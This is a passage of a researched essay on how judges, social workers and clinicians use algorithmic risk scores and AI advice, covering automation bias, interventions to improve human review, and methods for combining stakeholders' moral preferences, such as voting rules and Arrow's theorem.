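For example, if the score lowered r from 18 to 17 percent and raised b from 25 to 26 percent, errors would fall by one percentage point.

In the actual trial, showing the judge the score made no significant difference to errors, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants. The first analysis by Imai and colleagues had found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, with little effect on racial differences. These interim results cover about 40 percent of the trial's cases and come from one judge.

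The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70 percent of the time without the score and 75.5 percent of the time with it, so most of the apparent compliance would have happened anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report the 70 percent figure as how often judges who had the score followed it.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial in four Utah counties that covered 9,855 cases. The judges decided from paper files without a hearing, so they never saw the defendant. The percentages below are calculated from the counts and shares that the two research teams report.

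| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score favoured release without cash bail | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Judge released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

In both places, judges agreed with the score about six percentage points more often when they saw it. The consequences differed because the Dane County judge was already more lenient than the score, while the Utah judges were far harsher. In Dane County, the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. In Utah, even a small move towards the score meant that noticeably more people went free without paying.

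Whether judges should follow a score also depends on how good it is, and they may be right to override a mediocre one. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the score alone in Dane County would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Meta's Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also too harsh. The Dane County score, the Public Safety Assessment, is a short points system, whereas the New York algorithm was a more complex model that Kleinberg's team had trained for the purpose.

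Whether Utah's extra releases were an improvement depends on values as well as facts. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score estimates only what a defendant will do if released, not what cash bail would change. Two defendants may each have a 30 percent risk of rearrest. Bail might prevent one from offending but make no difference to the other, or even make things worse, for instance if the defendant lost a job while in jail. When the researchers gave more weight to the harm of bail itself, decisions made with the score were better under a wider range of assumptions.

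### When departures help

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to help judges find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the score, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so their estimate is still subject to the selective labels problem.

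Judges often departed from the score, and its influence faded over the years. Some departures look like a conflict of aims. Youth usually predicts more crime, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy, and judges were more lenient with young offenders. Other departures are harder to defend. Black defendants received longer sentences than the score and their other recorded characteristics explain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that judges may have favoured their own racial group, although the judges may also have known relevant facts missing from the data.

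Overrides also widened a racial gap in Kentucky, but in a different way. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which the economist Alex Albright found that judges in whiter counties followed the state's bail recommendations more closely, and that judges overrode the recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. A lenient recommendation therefore helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same score.

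Averages like these can hide skilled judges. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared 62 bail judges with the algorithm whose recommendations they received, and found that a minority improved on it when they overrode it. The researchers then collected details from case reports that the algorithm had not used. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. The successful judges may have done better because they chose more relevant facts, but with so few judges, this explanation is tentative. Still, the study suggests that a court could learn more from each judge's record of overrides than from an average across all of them.

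### Call screeners and a faulty score

A software fault at Allegheny County's hotline created an unplanned test of whether staff notice a wrong score. After the Allegheny Family Screening Tool began operating in August 2016, the fault gave it some incorrect inputs, often zeros where a family had a record. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the score staff saw with the score that correct data would have produced, using 11,802 reports from the first 17 months.

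Staff took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases that correct data would have placed in the highest-risk category, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

They also did not follow the tool blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, where they investigated 66 percent of all cases marked for investigation by default but 57 percent of those marked by mistake.

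The true score is only the tool's prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked what investigators decided. When staff investigated a case whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, investigators opened a case for services more than half the time, compared with 15 percent for other cases with scores in that range. The investigators had visited the families and did not see the score, so they had their own reasons to think these families needed help.

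The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because call screeners could still read the correct history in the county's database. They would have been less likely to notice a model that had learned the wrong patterns from accurate records.

### Who narrowed the racial gap?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines what the Allegheny tool would have done without the staff. The county later sent the researchers better data, and they published corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

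| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, but the gap was barely different from the one in their own earlier decisions. Staff kept the tool from widening the disparity, though these percentages alone are weak evidence that staff and the tool together reduced it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites two other studies that compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found that racial disparities fell.

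The simulated tool would also have led to more investigations overall, covering about 59 percent of these Black and white children, compared with about 47 percent when staff made the decisions. The comparison therefore reflects both a change in the cut-off and a change in which children are investigated. The cut-off does not explain the whole difference, because a Black child would have been 36 percent more likely than a white child to be investigated under the tool alone, but was 16 percent more likely when staff used the tool.

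A smaller disparity is an improvement only if it does not leave more children in danger, and it is unclear from the comparison with the tool alone whether it does. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff. With the corrected data, it was two points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better. They measure accuracy by whether a child later entered foster care, which depends partly on whether the county investigated.

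Staff may have narrowed the gap without thinking about race. One worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and dismissed a prison term from ten years ago as irrelevant. The tool counts such old records. If Black families have more of them at the same level of present danger, ignoring them will bring the two rates closer together.

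### A trial that followed every child

Grimon and Mills avoided much of the missing-outcome problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates a family. They ran their own randomised trial in a large Colorado county with a tool similar to Allegheny's. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and the teams recorded looking at the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

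Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the other group. On an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, they did better by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams achieved this without investigating more families, since about 30 percent of reports led to an investigation in both groups.

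More surprisingly, the teams did not become more likely to investigate children with high scores. They seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's history, which left them more time to think about the new allegation. Their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and compared past events with present ones. Investigators found injuries more often when they visited the families the teams had picked, and the children the teams had decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits for harm. The benefit was mostly in difficult cases, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty.

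Grimon and Mills also estimated the effect of simply investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this did no better than teams that saw the scores, although the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This is tentative evidence that the tool and the teams complement each other, plausibly because the tool used only the family's history, while the teams had also heard the allegation.

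The result needs to be replicated. If the tool had no effect, a difference in injuries at least this large would still occur about 7 percent of the time, and a difference in the combined index as large as the one observed would occur just under 5 percent of the time. The researchers had specified the six components in advance, but not the index that combined them. They found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or how often courts removed them from home. The tool also appeared to eliminate a large racial gap in investigations among low-scoring children, but the trial included only 170 Black children, far too few for a precise estimate.

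### Why officials seem to over-rely less

The field results look different from those of a 2019 laboratory study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which critics of risk scores often cite. In that study, laypeople recruited online predicted how defendants would behave, with or without a risk score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. The score also affected predictions about high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

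Participants in a study like this usually see only the facts that the algorithm has already used, so departing from the score mostly adds noise, and following it is sensible. A judge has also read the police officer's account, and a call screener has also heard the caller, so they may be lazy if they follow the score as often as the participants do.

Officials also have more reasons to disagree, including legal duties. Colorado's social workers had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history and a score of 1. Officials are also accountable for the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to justify their decisions showed less automation bias.

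Some laboratory participants also rely little on algorithms. In another experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the hiring experiments, some participants copied a biased system almost exactly, while others followed theirs loosely. Relying less on a score does not necessarily improve decisions. The Dane County judge kept an independent view but did not make fewer errors, and Virginia's judges used their score less and less while treating Black defendants more harshly than they would have by following it.

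Experience may explain part of the Allegheny result. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the call screeners had learned to read family records before the tool existed, so they could judge a case for themselves when the score was wrong. It is an open question whether screeners who have always worked with a score would catch the same errors.

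## Can human review be made to work better?

Allegheny's call screeners caught many wrong scores partly because they could look up a family's real history and knew how to read it. Reviewers elsewhere often lack these advantages, so researchers have looked for other ways to help them. A useful one makes reviewers more likely to reject bad advice but not good advice.

### Explaining the recommendation

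An explanation should let a reviewer check the basis for the machine's answer. If software labels a scan as showing cancer but highlights a surgical clip instead of a lump, the radiologist knows to ignore that result. This works only if the explanation looks worse when the answer is wrong, but a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict from a few facts whether a pupil would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Some also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

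The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw the neutral explanations followed the model more often than people who saw only its prediction, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came when the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

Studies of clinicians report more encouraging results, though some of the improvement may come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 studies. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 that measured it, and 23 of the 34 that measured diagnosis or other decisions found an improvement. But some of the studies compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy rose from 82.5 to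 87.7 percent with the prediction alone. Adding the explanation raised it to 88.5 percent, but the further gain was not significant.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians agreed with the AI on 86 percent of the images that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to make clinicians hesitate, such as showing them contrasting explanations.

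People who check the work of AI agents have a similar problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that users missed small but important errors in the usual long log of an agent's steps. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped users find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

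### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The best-known early test is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Online participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient three times in four.

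Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The researchers first compared the three forcing designs as a group with the other conditions, then checked for differences among the three and found none that were significant. These are the group results for identifying the ingredient to remove:

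| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Forcing hardly changed participants' overall score. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forcing lowered their score on the questions the AI got right from roughly 72 to 67 percent.

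Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues compared two ways for medical staff to work with a failing AI in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). In the trial, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in tests, but it was right on 90 percent of the first ten sounds, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

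Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, people who did this were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people, so the gap could be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that making people form a view first failed to help than that it did harm.

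The answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not get significantly worse, so they must have been giving up correct answers. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 percent led participants to doubt themselves when the AI disagreed with them. This explanation is tentative, but participants' confidence in their own answers did fall sooner than their trust in the AI.

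The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Few real systems go from 90 percent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, although a slower or patchier decline might be harder to notice. The participants also had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, either of which might have given them a reason to trust their own judgement.

The question reviewers are asked may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions seemed no better and possibly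 worse, so an employer can't assume that adding checks will improve review.

### Warning people that the machine makes mistakes

The EU's AI Act requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and a warning is the easiest way to make them aware. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an imaginary disease. Participants judged whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones, and a simulated AI always gave the wrong answer for one mix of cells.

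In the third experiment, the AI was wrong about samples with 60 percent dark cells. People without AI got 4 percent of those samples wrong. With the AI's advice, people who had not been warned got 35 percent wrong, and people who had been warned got 32 percent wrong. The warning barely reduced errors while the advice was on the screen, even though the samples were easy to judge.

The warning may have had more effect later. When the researchers switched the AI off, unwarned participants still got 24 percent of these samples wrong, compared with 15 percent for warned participants and 6 percent for those who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people picked up, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in this experiment. Their first two experiments support this conclusion better. In the first, telling people that the AI was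 wrong 20 percent of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80 percent of the time.

The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, which used a bias-awareness exercise instead of a warning about the AI, had similarly uncertain results.

### Showing the evidence without a recommendation

A hypothesis-driven system helps the person examine the evidence for different answers but doesn't recommend one. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared this with ordinary recommendations, using ideas from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell cases that contain what they are looking for from cases that don't. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying it is there.

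Suppose an investigator reviews 100 fraudulent and 100 honest benefit claims, catches 80 of the frauds and accuses 20 honest people. If a new screen lowers the investigator's criterion by 0.3 on the theory's usual scale without changing sensitivity, the investigator will catch 87 frauds and accuse 29 honest people. The number of correct decisions falls only from 160 to 158, but nine more honest people are accused.

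Benk and Miller found shifts of about this size. In each puzzle, their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without AI, depending on the design. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as those without AI. They took about 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who saw a plain recommendation.

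A lower criterion isn't always a fault. Participants without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations may have moved them towards a better balance. Whether a shift is harmful depends on how bad each kind of error is. But the screen shifts the criterion without anyone having chosen the change, and an agency that tracks only accuracy won't notice. It is unclear whether professionals would shift in the same way. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task were no less affected, but all the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles.

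### Finding out who was right

People can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments didn't let participants learn this. They found that only ten of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis had told participants the correct answer after each case.

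Berger and colleagues then compared results on the same scale as the original analysis, where zero means that people with AI did as well as the better of the two alone. The average was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though either figure could be due to chance. The difference was larger in studies where the AI gave explanations, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This makes sense if people need to see outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

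The positive figure for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 results and could also be due to chance. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was correct, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. This also counts somewhat against the theory, but twenty test cases may have been too few to learn from.

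Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A radiologist may not learn the result of a biopsy until weeks later. A call screener who closes a report may never learn whether the child was safe. Later removals from home would be a poor substitute for that information, because they also reflect any bias in judges' decisions.

### Time pressure and experience

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates available. They had only ten seconds per image for half the images in each round.

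With the AI's help, experts' average error in estimating the percentage of tumour cells fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample contains at least 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. When judged against that threshold, experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7 percent), and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 29. An AI can therefore improve estimates on average while making some decisions based on them worse.

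The 7 percent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often bad advice misled people. But experts who look at the same image twice sometimes change their minds even without advice, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure how often.

Time pressure seems to have made these harmful changes worse, though not more frequent. There were 19 in each condition, and the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points under time pressure. That comparison rests on very few cases, but the experts also relied on the AI significantly more when they were short of time.

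More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience also helped. The study's 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. A hospital that relies on senior staff to check the AI would therefore catch more errors but still miss many. In the heart-sound trial, experience made no detectable difference.

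### What the organisation can change

A better interface won't help a reviewer who has too many cases or whose manager discourages overrides. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations check whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need to judge independently. These conditions are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them.

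The experiments on time varied it only by seconds, so they can't show whether a referee who spends thirty minutes on a benefits ruling catches more errors than one who spends five. The evidence on authority is also indirect. Danish recruiters who were free to search beyond the AI's list contacted a more balanced group of candidates than the AI would have, but nobody assigned that freedom at random.

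Clear grounds for overriding the AI might also help, and the bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's experiment asked for them. For example, a county could adopt Meehl's rule and let supervisors depart from a score only when they can write down a decisive fact that the score leaves out. It could test the rule by applying it to half of its supervisors for six months.

Good records make such tests possible. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review article, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for right decisions that became wrong as well as wrong ones that were corrected. Asking for a first decision would be worthwhile for this comparison even if it did not improve the final decision.

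Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems for changes across many patients, such as a sudden rise in the share of heart sounds that the AI calls abnormal. A single doctor may see too few cases to notice such a change, but a hospital can spot it before learning which diagnoses were wrong.

Organisations can also test reviewers with planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Airports already do something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. For AI companies, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. A welfare agency could run such a test before adopting a tool, which would provide some of the evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

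The test needs to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent, while catching 60 of 100 would narrow the range to about 50 to 70 percent. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Reviewers might catch every wrong date of birth and still miss that a model overstates the risk for one neighbourhood.

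A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would also catch every planted error. The agency therefore has to mix in recommendations it knows to be correct and count how many of those its reviewers overturn.

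## Can people's differing values be measured and combined?

People don't agree on who should get a donated kidney, so an agency can't plant a known error in that decision the way it can plant a wrong date of birth in a file. Designers who want such decisions to reflect stakeholders' values have to ask people what they think, as the Pittsburgh food charity did, and then turn their answers into one rule. This requires answers stable enough to measure and an acceptable way of combining them.

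### The same dilemma in ten sessions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same moral question again. They asked online participants which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and facts in a different order to make the repeats harder to notice. The researchers designed three of these pairs to be easy and three to be hard. They analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

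In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants, had waited three years, was obese and could work more hours than A after the transplant. Respondents favoured A in 53 percent of answers.

On the easy pairs, people gave their own usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. On the hard pairs in the second study, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

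Carelessness does not seem to explain this. Participants in the second study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases. They also took longer to give their unusual answers, an average of 14 seconds on the pair above compared with 9 for their usual ones. People changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority, as the logistic choice formula predicts.

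Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often pairs of models chose the same patient across all possible cases.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| Imaginary person who always applies one fixed rule | 88% | 89% |

Two models of the same person disagreed on about a fifth of cases. More than half of that disagreement probably arose because sixty answers are too few to determine a model exactly. Even models of the perfectly consistent imaginary person disagreed on 11 or 12 percent of cases. The first two rows also make people look less consistent than they are, because the researchers used all of each person's sessions to fit the models that compare different people, which gave those models much more data.

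### Training on a single session

A system trained on one session records each answer as the person's settled view. If someone gives their usual answer to a hard pair 86 percent of the time, the system will record the opposite view about one time in seven. Asking in three separate sessions and keeping the more common answer would reduce that to about one time in nineteen, if the sessions are independent. Repeating the question won't help if a person is evenly split, and the system should record them as undecided.

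People waver on hard pairs, but leaving those pairs out would not solve the problem, because the answers to them reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration against another. Almost any plausible set of weights gives the same answer to an easy pair.

Pooling many people's answers cancels out some of each person's inconsistency, but it does not help a tool meant to reflect one doctor's judgement. A 53 percent majority in a group of 52 could also easily reverse on another day. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation should not rest on studies that never check whether answers change. Their participants were Americans recruited online with nothing at stake, so doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent.

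### Thresholds and changes of mind

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to study the reasoning behind such answers. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained why.

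Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that do not fit a simple weighted sum. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One reasoned that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Others counted waiting time only after about five years, because the researchers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A few thought that dependants mattered only if they were young.

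A small example shows why a weighted sum cannot represent the first of these rules. Suppose that someone treats having any dependants as worth five extra years of life, and ignores their number. This person would make two choices:

- a patient with one dependant and 10 years to gain over a patient with no dependants and 14 years to gain
- a patient with one dependant and 10 years to gain over a patient with two dependants and 8 years to gain

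Let w be the weight of each dependant in years of life. The first choice requires 10 + w > 14, so w must be more than 4. The second requires 10 + w > 8 + 2w, so w must be less than 2, which means no single weight fits both choices.

Four participants also changed their minds during the interviews about what mattered, including one who had said working hours should not count and then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements. Many said weighing factors best described their method, but they could say only which factors weighed more, not by how much.

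Some of their concerns were also about past conduct or fairness, which are hard to trade against future benefits. A weighted sum can subtract points for a past crime, but enough extra years of life will always make up for the lost points. Someone who thinks a serious crime should rule a patient out, or should never count at all, would reject this trade-off.

The simple models still predict well. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that can learn thresholds and let one fact change the importance of another, and tested them on the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. An ordinary logistic model predicted 90 percent of new answers in the first study and 89 percent in the second, and the best of the new models predicted 90 percent in both. The new models had a clearer advantage only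 on simulated people whom the researchers had programmed to use rules of thumb, predicting 89 percent of answers against the logistic model's 85 percent.

For real people, the new model mostly improved understanding of their values. It raised accuracy for one participant only from 76 to 78 percent, but showed that this person cared about years of life only when the patient had no dependants, and gave a first dependant far more weight than a second.

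A hospital that only wants to predict people's choices in familiar cases therefore loses little by using a weighted sum. Unfamiliar cases are riskier. For example, a model fitted to patients with up to two dependants would give a patient with six a huge advantage, which someone who cares only whether a patient has dependants would reject. A refused patient may also want to know why, and the fitted weights may not reflect how anyone actually reasoned.

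Another option is to infer values from what people do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed a method for this, but tested it only in two simulated settings, firefighting and choosing a route by road. They note the basic difficulty that many sets of values can explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who takes the motorway may care about speed, safety or both.

### Nine people, three winners

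Suppose nine stakeholders who know exactly what they want are choosing between three policies for allocating kidneys. Policy A favours the patient who would gain the most years of life, policy C favours the patient who has waited longest, and policy B gives some weight to both criteria.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
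| 2 | B | C | A |

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins, so A wins with four. Yet the other five of the nine people prefer both B and C to A, so A would lose a head-to-head vote against either one.

The Borda count, a points system like the food charity's, gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third. A gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, B gets 4 + 3 + 2 × 2 = 11, and C gets 3 × 2 + 2 = 8. B wins, and would also beat A by 5–4 and C by 6–3 in direct contests.

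A runoff makes C the winner. It eliminates B, which has the fewest first choices, and B's two supporters move to C, which then beats A by 5–4. Each policy can therefore win under some voting rule without anyone changing their mind, so whoever chooses the rule may decide the outcome.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule of this kind can have every property people might reasonably want. He considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Consistent here means that if the group ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranks X above Z. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

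- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two, and not on where anyone places a third option.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.

Deciding each pair of options by majority vote meets the three conditions but can produce an inconsistent ranking. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

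The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking but breaks the second condition. Suppose A's four supporters in the kidney example move C above B, so they now rank A, C, B. B's score falls from 11 to 7, while A's stays at 8. The group now ranks A above B, although no voter has changed the order in which they rank those two.

With only two options, majority voting meets every condition of the theorem. It can also work with more options. If, for example, the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their favourite, majority votes between pairs cannot form a cycle, and with an odd number of voters the middle person's favourite wins. The nine stakeholders fit this pattern. When they are ordered by favourite from A to C, the fifth person favours B, so B wins. The theorem therefore does not show that all voting rules are equally bad or that group decisions are meaningless.

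Decision thresholds may often fit it too, because a person whose ideal threshold is 0.1 will usually prefer 0.2 to 0.4. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. A rule that considers how strongly people feel can avoid the theorem's conclusion, but then someone has to compare how strongly different people feel.

### When an average satisfies nobody

A compromise reached by averaging can reflect values that nobody holds. Suppose two officials at a child-welfare hotline disagree about how high the risk must be to investigate a report. The first wants a threshold of 10 percent, because they think a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The second wants 50 percent, because they think both errors are equally bad. The average, 30 percent, treats a miss as about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which neither official believes. The county would then close a report with a 20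 percent risk, which the first official would investigate, and investigate one with a 40 percent risk, which the second would close.

The officials might still accept 0.3 as a compromise, since each gets their way over half of the disputed range. But they could also average the cost ratios behind their thresholds, 9 and 1, which gives a ratio of 5 and a threshold of 1 / (1 + 5), or about 0.17. The first official would much prefer that method.

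### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to combine moral views in this way used the Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as their size, the age and sex of their members, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million of these choices from 1.3 million people to build a system that could choose for the car. They estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, then averaged the weights in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to work out what each of 1.3 million people would choose. The system scores each possible outcome with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest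 score. They meant it only for cases where the car can't avoid harm and the law doesn't settle what to do.

The researchers compared this shortcut with a Borda count based on the individual models on 3,000 dilemmas. The two methods agreed 98.2 percent of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1 percent when there were ten. The average is therefore a good substitute for the Borda count, but the individual models may be inaccurate because each person had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 voters whose true preferences were known, 30 choices per voter led to the right group decision 84 percent of the time, and 100 choices led to it 92 percent of the time.

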